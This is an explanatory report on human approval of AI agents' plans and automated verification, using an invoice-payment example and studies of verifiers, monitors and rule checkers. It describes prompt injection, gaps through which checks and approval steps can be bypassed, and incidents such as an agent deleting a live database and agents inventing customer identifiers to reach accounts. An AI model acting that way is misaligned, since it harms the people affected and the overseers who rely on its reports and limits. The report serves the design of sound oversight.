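# Human approval of an AI agent's plan before execution, and how it fits with automated verification

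## What is an approval step, and where does it come in an agent's work?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools to send mail, run commands, change records or make payments. An approval step pauses that work until a person approves, rejects or amends what the agent proposes. Many agents also have a verifier, software that checks a plan or an action against stated rules before it runs, so the person often reviews a request that the verifier has already checked.

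Developers add the pause because some mistakes are hard to undo. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that an agent may pick the wrong tool, or the right tool with the wrong values. A failed lookup does little harm, since the agent can try again, but repeated attempts at changing a business database are risky. An agent may also obey text that looks like an instruction in a document or web page it reads, an attack called prompt injection. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends user confirmation as a safeguard against this attack.

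### From request to execution

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. The agent's plan has five steps: read the invoices, match them to orders, remove duplicates, prepare the payments and send them. The firm's three rules are that the agent may pay only suppliers on the firm's list, may not pay anything twice, and must keep the total under 10,000.

The work passes through five stages: request, plan, automated check, approval and execution. The request may be a single sentence from the bookkeeper that leaves much unspecified, such as what to do about a disputed invoice. It goes to the planning stage with a description of the tools the agent can use.

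The planning stage turns the request into a list of steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design in which a planner component writes the whole plan and an executor component carries it out step by step. The plan can be a numbered list in ordinary language, or structured data that names a task and the tool it needs for every step. Software can check the structured form much more easily.

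The verifier then receives the plan and the firm's rules, and returns a validation result: pass, fail, or unknown when evidence is missing. It can confirm that the duplicate-removal step comes before the payment step. It can add up the payments only if the plan contains the amounts. If the agent has not yet opened the invoices, the result on the 10,000 limit is unknown.

Some checks also change the plan. Google's coding agent Jules has a second agent that criticises and refines a plan before any code runs. Jules uses this critic for plans that no person has to review. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026), which measures how often tasks fail rather than how much harm is prevented.

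At the approval step, the person receives the plan, preferably with the validation result and enough background to judge it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that developers supply the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences with the proposed action. The person's decision and any changes then go to the executor.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that, during execution, the executor have access only to the tool that the current step needs. An agent that is still matching invoices to orders then cannot send money. They also point out that if the plan is fixed before the agent reads any outside material, text hidden in an invoice cannot add a new step. The hidden text can still corrupt a value that a later step uses, such as an account number.

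The firm can have the agent read the invoices before or after it writes the plan. If the agent reads them first, the bookkeeper can see every payee and amount, but hidden text could have influenced the plan. If the agent plans first, the steps are safer from interference, but the amounts are missing.

Many agents never write a full plan. They choose one action, look at the result and choose the next, a pattern known as ReAct. For these agents, the check and the approval, if there are any, repeat with each action.

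### What the person approves

In plan approval, a person makes one decision on the whole plan before the first step. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then presents a plan. Anthropic says that in most sessions, edits are blocked until the user approves. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation recommends a similar mode for unclear requirements and large restructurings, and advises skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renames. In the invoice case, the bookkeeper reads five steps and answers once. She may notice that no step checks whether the goods arrived, but she will not notice a payment of 4,800 that should have been 480 unless the plan lists the amounts.

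Action approval, often called a permission prompt, is a decision on a single step just before it runs. Here the bookkeeper sees the payee, the account and the amount, but only one piece of the work at a time. If the agent sends eleven payments separately, she has eleven requests to answer. Toolkits can group the requests, but that does not reduce the number of decisions. In the default mode of LangChain's toolkit, one pause lists every call that needs review, and the reviewer answers each in order.

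A product can combine approval of a plan with approval of individual actions. When Claude Code users approve a plan, they also choose, in the same prompt, whether to review each edit by hand or let the work continue under a more permissive setting. That choice affects how many later decisions they will face.

Review of finished work comes after execution. Google's *Reviewing code changes* explains how the user can inspect the changes Jules has made to each file in its virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. This can be early enough for code, since a programmer can discard a bad change before it reaches the live product. A bookkeeper reviewing paid invoices may also find an error, but only after the money has left the account. Such a review is therefore an approval step only for actions that haven't happened yet, such as releasing the code.

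The person has three basic replies: approve the proposal as it stands, reject it, or amend it before it runs, for example by correcting the amount of a payment. A rejection need not end the task, because the person can usually attach a reason, and Anthropic notes that its model receives the message and may adjust its approach. LangChain's documentation advises keeping edits small, because a large one may lead the model to reconsider the task and run the tool more than once. With a payment tool, that could break the firm's rule against paying twice.

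Some products add a reply that approves the current action and gives standing permission for later actions that match it, so those run without a prompt.

### How the pause works

AWS's worked example is an assistant for employees who want time off. The developer lets the agent look up leave balances freely, but marks the function that books leave as one that needs confirmation. An employee asks for three days off. The exchange then runs as follows:

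1. The agent selects the booking function and fills in its parameters, the number of days and the start date.
2. It returns the function and those values to the application, with an identifier for the request, and waits.
3. The application shows the values to the employee, with one button to confirm and one to reject.
4. The employee's answer goes back to the agent. The function runs if the answer is "confirm" and does not run if the answer is "deny".

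In this version, the employee can only answer yes or no. In a variant called return of control, the employee sees a form and can edit the values, for instance to correct a start date mistakenly set to a Sunday. The application, rather than the agent, then books the leave.

AWS points out that a user can change the form after the agent has checked the request. Suppose the employee has five days of leave and requests three. The agent checks the request against the balance and hands over the form, and the employee changes the three to 100. The agent checked only the old number, so the new one goes unchecked unless the booking system checks it. Similarly, if the bookkeeper raises an invoice payment so that the total passes 10,000, the earlier validation result no longer applies and the amended plan needs another check.

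AWS has since renamed this product, which closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. Current toolkits use much the same mechanism. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved state. The application enters the decision and resumes the same run from that state. The state can be stored, so the person may answer hours later. If an agent has delegated part of the job to another agent, the request still appears in the main run, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*.

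Products differ on what happens if nobody answers. AWS advises developers in its security guidance to set a time limit and, typically, to block the operation when it expires. In Jules, by contrast, a timer eventually approves the plan if the user navigates away, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, so a plan can go ahead without any person having approved it.

### Verification, validation and approval

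Writers on agents use these words loosely. AWS calls the employee's click "human validation". Del Rosario and colleagues use "Verifier" for whatever inspects the plan, which may be another model, a rule-based program or a human expert. They use "Plan-Validate-Execute" in one passage to mean that an expert must approve the plan, and in another to mean an automated check. OpenAI separates automated checks from human approval more clearly. Its guardrails validate automatically, while human review pauses the run, but its definition of human review still allows "a person or policy" to make the decision.

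In this report, a verifier is always software and returns a validation result, while approval comes from a person. A model that decides in the person's place whether to approve an action is an automated reviewer. It is in effect a verifier that releases any action that passes its check, without asking anyone. The difference between approval and validation matters to anyone who wants to know whether a person looked at a payment.

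### Misses and false alarms

A verifier and a person can both make two kinds of error when checking a plan or action. A miss is letting a harmful one through, and a false alarm is stopping a harmless one.

| | The check lets it through | The check stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Miss | Correct stop |
| **Harmless** | Correct release | False alarm |

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm an invoice in a listed supplier's name but with a different bank account. A verifier that only compares names with the list will miss the fraud, and so will the bookkeeper if she then approves the payment. Now suppose a real supplier has changed its trading name and nobody has updated the list. The verifier will raise a false alarm by stopping a genuine invoice. The bookkeeper can also raise one by rejecting an annual insurance bill because it looks too large. When the verifier's result is unknown, the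 system causes a false alarm if it blocks a genuine payment for lack of evidence, and a miss if it lets a fraudulent one run.

The miss rate is the share of harmful proposals that a check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that it stops. For example, if 10 of 200 proposed payments are harmful, a verifier that stops 8 of the 10 has a miss rate of 20%. If it also stops 19 of the 190 harmless payments, its false alarm rate is 10%. Even at that rate, 19 of the 27 payments it stops, about 70%, are harmless, because harmless payments are much more common than harmful ones.

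A stricter check usually lowers the rate of misses and raises the rate of false alarms. A verifier that stops every payment has no misses but is useless to the firm. False alarms also take time to sort out, and a long run of harmless requests leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

### How common approval is

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen had runtime approval, a pause in which the user decides on an operation. Sixteen limited the files, tools and networks that an agent can reach, and 14 gave the agent written rules for its behaviour. Systems often combine all three.

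Wang and colleagues found mostly action approval, where the user is prompted to approve each command or tool call. Their example of plan approval in a commercial product is the coding agent Devin, where the user approves the plan and, separately, the finished code change. Claude Code, Jules and xAI's agent also offer plan approval. Wang and colleagues also found that the most common prompts tend to give the user the least information, often just the raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes show more.

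The count has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, and one researcher classified most of the material while a second did spot checks. Their list names only 13 of the 15 systems. Some entries, such as LangChain, are toolkits in which approval exists only if a developer switches it on. The figure of 15 therefore shows how many systems offer approval, but not how often people use it.

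Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to a summary by the software firm Darwin AI, 73% of agent actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. The 73% may well include cases where people were following the work without approving each action.

Anthropic has also changed Claude Code's default settings since the April count. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in a mode where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Users still see a prompt when a rule they wrote requires one, and they can switch back to manual approval. Claude Code would still count among the 15, but a new user who keeps the defaults will see few permission prompts.

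## What does an automated check of a plan establish?

A pass means that the verifier found no violation of its rules in a plan or action, based on the information it had about the tools and the data. Some verifiers use mathematical proof and others use a second language model's assessment, so one pass can be much stronger evidence of compliance than another.

### Four kinds of check

The simplest verifier applies fixed rules to each request. For an invoice payment, it could check that the payee is on the firm's supplier list and that the total is within the 10,000 limit. It always gives the same answer for the same request, and a pass shows only that the payment met those two conditions.

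*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a check of this kind on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the valid ones. Its tests of syntax and of whether the program exists caught half of all the errors. All the false alarms came from its test of a command's options, which relies on the program's help text and goes wrong where that text is incomplete. But a valid command can still do the wrong thing, such as delete the wrong folder.

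A contract covers one tool and states what must hold before a call (the precondition) and what the tool guarantees afterwards (the postcondition). The firm's payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid account, and guarantee a confirmation number. If the check passes before the call, the tool will receive acceptable values. The verifier can check the guarantee only after the tool has run.

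Model checking checks the whole plan. A person or a language model rewrites the plan as a set of states with permitted transitions between them, and the rules as formulas about sequences of states. A program called a model checker then searches for a path through the states that breaks a rule. If a complete search finds none, that proves the plan follows the rules, but the proof covers only the rewritten version of the plan.

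The fourth kind of verifier is a language model acting as a judge. It can apply rules that are hard to put into a formula, such as that an email must fit what the user asked for, but its approval is an opinion and doesn't prove that the rules were followed. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a judge that sees the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the proposed call with all its values and a description of the tool, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block", and the system also blocks the call if the judge crashes or times out. The judge in *OSGuard* (2026) can also block an action as unrelated to the task, and it gives the agent a short reason so the agent can propose something else. Claude Code's auto mode also uses a model as a judge to review actions.

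### Whole plans and single actions

A check of the whole plan can reject a bad sequence of actions before the agent starts, but it often lacks the actual values those actions will use. A check of each action has those values and a record of what the agent has already done, but no information about what the agent will do next.

A check before each tool call and a check of the whole plan can settle different rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for rules about sequences of tool calls and tests the rules before each call. This method works for "No payment before a match", because the record shows whether the match came first. It doesn't work for a rule that every payment must eventually appear in the firm's ledger, because a missing entry may still be added later, so no single call breaks the rule. *AgentLTL* leaves such rules until the run is over, when the verifier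 can report a violation but can no longer prevent it. A check of the whole plan can settle the matter at the start, by testing whether every route through the plan includes the ledger entry.

Harm can also build up over steps that look harmless individually. Three payments of 4,000 are each under the firm's limit but together exceed it, and a verifier detects this only if it adds them up. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to judge single steps and reports a manual review of the model's 575 errors. Of the 268 misses, 47 (17.5%) involved a risk that spread over several steps.

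### The invoice plan under a model checker

Suppose the agent proposes this routine for each invoice:

1. **Read** the invoice. If it is due today, go to Pay. Otherwise go to Match.
2. **Match** the invoice to an order. If it matches, go to Pay. Otherwise put it on hold.
3. **Pay** the invoice. If the bank confirms, finish. If no confirmation arrives, go to Pay again.

The model keeps track of two facts about the invoice: whether the agent has matched it, and how many payments have left the account. The two rules can then be written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

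- No payment before a match: G (pay → matched)
- No invoice paid twice: G (payments ≤ 1)

G means "at every step", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, then so is the right". The first formula therefore requires that whenever the agent pays an invoice, it has already matched that invoice.

When a rule fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a specific route that breaks the rule. Here one short route breaks both:

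| Step | Action | Matched? | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the invoice, which is due today | No | 0 |
| 2 | Pay; the money leaves, but the confirmation is lost | No | 1 |
| 3 | Pay again | No | 2 |

Step 2 breaks the first rule and step 3 the second. Removing the shortcut for urgent invoices would fix only the first fault, because a matched invoice can reach the same retry. The agent therefore has to change both parts:

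1. **Read** the invoice and go to Match.
2. **Match** the invoice to an order. If it matches, go to Pay. Otherwise put it on hold.
3. **Pay** the invoice. If the bank confirms, finish. If no confirmation arrives, go to Look up.
4. **Look up** the payment at the bank. If it is there, finish. Otherwise put the invoice on hold for the bookkeeper.

This version has only four possible routes. On each, the match comes before any payment and the agent pays at most once, so the plan passes.

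The checker found the double payment only because the model allowed for a lost confirmation. If whoever wrote the model had assumed that no confirmation means no payment, the retry would have passed the second rule.

A language model may do the rewriting. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used GPT-4o and GPT-5 to turn written plans into input for NuSMV, a model checker. VeriPlan, a planning tool for end users, also uses model checking. One method available in NuSMV combines the starting state, the permitted transitions and the opposite of the rule into a single formula. Any solution is a counterexample. The method searches only up to a chosen number of steps, so finding no counterexample rules out violations only up to that length.

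With GPT-5, this route classified 95.9% of plans correctly as valid or invalid, excluding the 6.9% that came back as unknown because of translation errors. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o also did better when asked directly (80.4%, against 52.1% by the formal route). The formal route produces a model that people can inspect and a counterexample when a rule fails. However, Ramani and colleagues found that some of the formal models GPT-5 produced passed without fully reflecting the original plan, so the proof was about a different plan.

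### Soteria, from the plan to the pending call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines verification of the whole plan with contracts and a check on each call. A language model drafts the rules and contracts from a company's written policy and tool descriptions, and people then correct the draft, which took a few hours for each of the three sets of test tasks.

The paper's main example is a request to cancel an airline reservation. The policy requires the agent to check first that the passenger hasn't already flown any of the flights. The agent's first plan looks up the reservation, checks whether the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels if so. No path through the plan includes the check for flown flights, so Soteria rejects it before any tool runs and returns the failed rule to the planner. Soteria also rejects plans that could get stuck with no permitted next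 step. The planner can retry up to eight times. If no plan passes completely, Soteria runs the best partly verified one and relies on the later checks.

When the agent starts work, each tool call goes through two stages. Soteria first holds the call as pending, with all its values filled in. What happens next depends on the decision and the result:

- **Approval given:** the tool runs, Soteria records the result, and the plan moves on.
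- **Approval denied:** Soteria clears the pending call and gives the agent the reason, and the agent tries again. An agent that tries to cancel too early learns that it must first check for flown flights.
- **Result breaks the contract:** the whole run stops. This would happen if the cancellation tool returned a reservation that was still active. The proof relied on the contract, so it no longer holds.
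- **Tool fails to run:** the agent receives the error, for instance a network timeout, and can retry from the same point.

In Soteria, software decides whether to approve a pending call. A monitor adds the call to the record of earlier calls and tests whether any rule would then fail. A person could make that decision at the same point instead. Stopping the run after a contract is broken doesn't undo the call, which has already taken effect.

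In this guided mode, the agent may leave the plan, for example to look up a second reservation, as long as it breaks no rule. A strict mode accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call that the plan doesn't list at that point.

He and colleagues tested the guided mode on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no violations. The alternatives, which included a language model as judge and two rule-based monitors, avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks. Soteria enforced the same rules the researchers used to count violations, so one would expect a nearly perfect score. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

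Verifying a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as verified, because the agent may not follow the plan. The airline tasks were used to test the parts of the system separately. With GPT-5.4-mini, 74% of tasks were free of violations when the agent worked from an unverified plan. Verifying the plan raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. With Gemini 3 Flash, verification raised the figure only from 54% to 56%, and the full system again reached 100%.

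The plans helped agents finish their work. With them, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% under the best alternative, although the average cost per task rose from $0.32 with no guardrail to $0.80. On a set of long tasks involving files and documents, the same model completed 30.2% with no guardrail and only 18.6% with Soteria. But most of the unguarded completions broke a rule, leaving only 11.6% of tasks completed without a violation. The advantage can also be small. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% on the airline tasks and AgentSpec, a simpler rule monitor, averaged 48.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

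### Checking that an approval step exists

A verifier can also check whether a workflow includes a human approval step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that of 18 agent workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring such a step.

In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) tested their tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with typical mistakes included on purpose. Five had structural defects, such as a step that leads nowhere, and ten had no human gate, though some of those ten were low-risk tasks that arguably didn't need one. Because the workflows were written for the test, these figures do not show how common such faults are.

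Agentproof represents a workflow as a graph, a set of steps joined by arrows. Its basic test checks only whether the graph contains a human step. That is weak evidence, since the step could be on a branch that payments never use. In a stronger version, the developer lists the sensitive tools, and the software removes every human step from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, there is a route without approval. Suppose the firm had put the bookkeeper's approval between Match and Pay in the faulty invoice plan. The shortcut for urgent invoices goes straight from Read to Pay, so the search would find that route.

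Software can establish that every route to a payment passes through an approval step, provided it reads the workflow correctly. In workflows built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would overlook a step called "manager sign-off". The check covers only the workflow, so it provides no evidence about whether the approver reads the request.

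### What checking costs in completed tasks

After a verifier blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to finish. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The agent acted unchecked in some conversations, while in the others the same language model also served as planner and verifier. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked conversations.

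With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without any violation, often because they made up an identifier. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so an unchecked agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop gave the agent access to an account.

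Dantas and colleagues list this finding as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The figures in Sah and colleagues don't support that reading. The table compares the unchecked agent with the one whose verifier had the company's rules:

| | All completed tasks: unchecked | All completed tasks: checked | Without a violation: unchecked | Without a violation: checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
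| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was close to zero without the verifier and rose slightly, if at all, with it. The share of tasks completed fell by at most 3.4 percentage points, but the checked agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

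Sah and colleagues put the rate of recovery after a block at about 5–21%. The checked agents did only slightly better without blocks, succeeding in 21.3% of conversations with no block or tool error and 18.7% of those with blocks but no tool errors. Both models were already weak at these tasks, so the results may not carry over to stronger agents.

The system's response after it blocks a call seems to matter a good deal. Elkoussy and Perez compared two responses across seven models. Blocking a call with a warning, but letting the agent insist, improved compliance for five models. Ending the run after repeated violations gave the worst results for four, since the agent had no chance to correct itself. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports guardrails that recovered 19.9% of failures with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden call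 with a permitted one. With GPT-5, it raised task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The evidence is thin overall. Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of nine main claims in the field and gave seven of them, including the verifier tax, the lowest rating.

### What a pass leaves open

The rules a plan is checked against may be wrong or incomplete. One of the sample policies in Xavier and colleagues is meant to ensure that software deployments are approved, but it requires an approval after each deployment and before the next, so a workflow that deploys first and gets approval afterwards would pass. Errors like this are easy to make when translating ordinary language into formulas. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. The result was well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best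 specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do much better, but they could still produce a formula that looks correct and means something else.

The verifier's model of the world may also be wrong. *GAVEL* (2026) describes a planner that simulates each plan on a map of objects' estimated locations and repairs faults by adding steps, such as opening a container before reaching inside. If someone has moved an object, the plan can pass the simulation but fail during execution. The repaired invoice plan has a similar weakness. If a supplier sends the same bill twice under different numbers, the model treats it as two invoices, and the agent can pay each one once without breaking a rule. In Soteria, the proof depends on each tool behaving as its contract specifies.

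Finally, some steps may be unknown at the time of the check. According to Dantas and colleagues, methods that verify a whole plan need it to be fixed, but most agents in use decide what to do as they go. They also say that existing systems can verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Soteria's plan verifier doesn't accept loops, so the retry alone would make it reject the original invoice plan. Even a short, fixed plan can leave a result unknown. For example, a check can't determine whether the invoices are within the 10,000 limit before the agent has opened them.

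## Why ask a person about a plan that has already passed?

The firm's repaired invoice plan passes every check. Suppose one of the month's bills is for 2,300 from an office chair supplier. The bill matches an order and breaks none of the firm's rules. But yesterday the owner told the supplier by phone that four of the chairs had arrived broken, and they agreed that the firm would hold the payment until replacements came. If the agent asks the owner to approve the plan, she will remove this payment, which would otherwise go out.

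The verifier worked correctly here, because it checks the plan only against the firm's rules. The owner checks it against what she wants, including things she has never written down. She may also notice that no rule forbids paying disputed bills, and add one.

With that rule, software could catch the next case, but only if somebody records the dispute where the verifier can read it. Similarly, the approval request has to go to someone who knows about the dispute. The bookkeeper didn't take the call, so she would probably approve the payment.

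Two other reasons to ask a person apply even when no information is missing. Some actions need a person's permission, however accurate the software is, and someone has to be accountable for what the agent does.

### Can a model work out what the person wants?

A good enough model might infer the owner's wishes from her request and her past decisions, and then nobody would need to ask her. Wang and colleagues argue that a person's own statement of intent is more fundamental than a model's inference, for five reasons:

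1. Requests are imprecise, so a model that compares actions with the request is using a poor standard. "Fix this bug" leaves most of the details open. A request to read a file and follow its instructions accidentally authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file.
2. Some of the information needed is missing from the request altogether, and no model can supply it. An action can look relevant to the task and still cross a line that the user never mentioned.
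3. A language model that judges an agent is open to the same attacks as the agent. If hidden text can mislead one, it may mislead the other.
4. A direct statement is more reliable than an inference. Software can apply a rule that allows reading only inside the project folder without any guesswork. A model that has to decide whether opening the computer's list of user accounts is relevant to repairing a web app must guess at the user's circumstances.
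5. Companies that sell agents have settled on human control. None of the 21 systems in the April 2026 survey relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent.

Wang and colleagues say that two of these problems, the missing information and the judge's exposure to attack, will remain no matter how capable models become. They are largely right about the missing information. Neither the request nor the invoice mentions the phone call, and a more capable model can't deduce it. But what is missing also depends on what the agent can read, so if the firm transcribes its calls and gives the agent access to the transcripts, the agent could find the dispute.

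A better model may also notice that it lacks something and ask. Wang and colleagues cite tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask for clarification raised their success at software tasks by up to 74%. This is evidence for asking questions early rather than for asking a person to approve a finished plan.

The argument about attacks is weaker. A judge that never reads the invoice can't follow instructions hidden in it, and better training may make such attacks succeed less often. Fixed rules and model checkers don't follow instructions in the text at all. An attacker can also fool a person, for example with a convincing invoice.

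The other three reasons weaken as models improve. Better models infer more accurately what a vague request means, so direct statements have less of an advantage, although a fixed rule is still easier to inspect. The survey covers one point in time, and Claude Code's current default, in which a second model reviews actions, already differs from what it found. Companies may also have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build. Wang and colleagues describe human participation in its current form as broken, so the popularity of approval prompts is weak evidence that they work.

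### Permission in advance

Even if an agent could predict the owner's answer every time, its prediction would not be permission. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking has not been given permission, even if he correctly guesses that the owner would agree. Similarly, a payment that the owner would have approved is unauthorised if nobody with the right to spend the firm's money has agreed to it. Existing tools also can't predict approval perfectly. AutoPermissions, cited by Wang and colleagues, predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy.

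Banks face this problem when a customer's agent contacts them. Chia Der Jiun heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In November 2026 he said that a bank can't tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or whether it is following its instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would show the bank whom the agent represents and what authority it has.

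People often give permission in advance, though, through standing orders and spending limits. The owner could tell the agent once that it may pay any matched invoice under 1,000, and it could then make those payments without asking her again. So the need for permission shows that a person must agree at some point, but not that she must approve every plan.

The approver must also have the authority the plan requires. If only the owner may commit the firm to payments above 5,000, the bookkeeper can't authorise a payment of 6,000, however carefully she reads the request.

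### Approving the rules instead of the plan

If permission can come in advance, a person could approve the rules and leave each plan to the verifier. This is the main alternative to plan approval, and it means one careful decision can cover hundreds of plans. Wang and colleagues' point about direct statements supports approving rules at least as well as it supports approving plans, since their example is a rule about folders.

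The rules are hard to get right. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't write in formal policy languages. When a language model wrote the rules for AgentSpec, a rule monitor, it missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones. A permission that is too broad can also cause harm long after someone has granted it. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a development task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems.

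Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, describe a planner in which a language model drafts the rules and the user corrects them. Their main example is a family counsellor who has to take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital rules allow her to escort only one at a time. One of the relatives is in conflict with both of the others and must not be left alone with either. The process has six steps:

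1. The counsellor types her request and its constraints in ordinary language, and GPT-4 drafts a plan.
2. A rule translator, also built on GPT-4, picks out the constraints and sorts them into six types, such as events that must happen in a certain order. It turns each one into a formula in linear temporal logic, and then into the input language of a model checker called PRISM.
3. The translator puts the formulas back into ordinary language. The counsellor ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. Only the ticked rules count.
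4. She sets a slider for the strictness of each rule. At 100%, any violation makes the plan invalid. At lower settings, a plan can break the rule and still pass, with a notice to the user, and the checker is less likely to test that rule at all.
5. The model checker examines the plan and returns either a pass or a list of broken rules. Both the counsellor and the planner receive the result.
6. The planner tries again, up to three attempts in all. If none passes, the counsellor can change the rules or the sliders and start another round.

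In the example, the counsellor responds to several failed attempts by lowering one rule to 50%, so that she might escort two people at once. This was unnecessary, because the task is a version of the river-crossing puzzle and can be solved without breaking any rule. She first takes the relative who is in both conflicts. She then takes the second relative and brings the first one back, takes the third, and returns for the first. It is also doubtful that a counsellor has the authority to relax a hospital's safety rule, so approving the rules raises the same question of authority as approving the plan.

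Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people. Each person tried the full version, a version without the sliders, a version without the translator, and a plain language model, and rated them on seven-point scales. They found the full version significantly more useful than all three alternatives. They also rated it higher for satisfaction and output quality than the plain model or the version without the translator. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

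The version without the translator is the most informative about approving rules, because the model checker still ran but people couldn't correct the rules it used. Five of the 12 gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their constraints. One of them said that with wrong rules, they would have to check every solution by hand anyway.

These ratings measure people's impressions, not whether the plans were correct or whether people noticed every badly translated rule. Four participants were also unsure what the slider settings did.

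The interviews give some support for showing people the plan as well. While comparing weekly schedules, one participant marked down those that put meetings after a workout. Another preferred cooking plans that started with preparing all the ingredients. They could have stated these preferences as rules, but they seem to have thought of them only when they had plans to compare. Someone who approves only the rules may never think of such preferences.

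### Approving examples

A person can also approve examples of what the rules allow. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a planner that turns a farmer's request into a robot mission. One language-model agent writes the mission. Another works separately from the same request and writes a formula that specifies what a correct mission must do. The two compare only the number of tasks each found, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin saw that sharing more biased the agents.

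Software then generates sample runs that satisfy the formula. An arbiter, which can be a person or another model, decides whether the runs match the request. Suppose the robot has to measure the temperature at the northernmost tree and, if it is below 30°C, take a carbon dioxide reading. In one sample run, the robot moves to the tree, measures a temperature below 30°C and takes the carbon dioxide reading. If the arbiter rejects the runs, the system generates a new formula. If the arbiter accepts them, a model checker tests the mission against the formula, and a mission that fails goes back for rewriting.

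A farmer can judge such a run without reading any logic. How well farmers would do so is unknown, because GPT-5 was the arbiter in all the reported experiments. The planner succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts across 14 missions. It succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts with explicit requests and 19 of 25 with vaguer ones, which used words such as "low" instead of a temperature. All 20 attempts at missions that came from farmers succeeded, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin had selected those missions from about 50 to suit what the system could do.

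One request was for two carbon dioxide readings of two neighbouring trees. This could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two between them. GPT-5 rejected the sample runs, and the agent that wrote the formula changed its interpretation. But GPT-5 could only judge which meaning was more likely, while the person who made the request would know which one they meant.

A person's approval might not have caught another problem. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have had to leave the field. He had estimated the length himself and would presumably have approved the plan. A rule that kept the robot inside the field's boundary would have blocked the plan. The results list a mission with a 300-foot row as successful in all five attempts, so success there means that the mission matched the request, not that it was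 safe to run. People know best what they want, but they can get facts wrong, and software can check some facts more reliably.

### Why the check comes before the approval

In the farm planner, the arbiter approves the specification before the formal check because the software checks the mission against that specification. For the plan itself, it makes more sense to ask for approval after the check and before execution.

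Suppose the agent writes ten plans and four of them fail the check, each needing one repair. If the owner approves plans before the check, she makes ten decisions and then four more on the repaired plans, 14 in all. If the check comes first, she makes only ten decisions. Asking her before the check could waste much more of her attention if the planner retries several times, as Soteria's can.

A person who approved a plan has to decide again after it is repaired, because the repair changes what she approved. The repaired invoice plan, for example, no longer pays urgent bills immediately, so an owner who was happy with the original might object that an important supplier will now be paid late.

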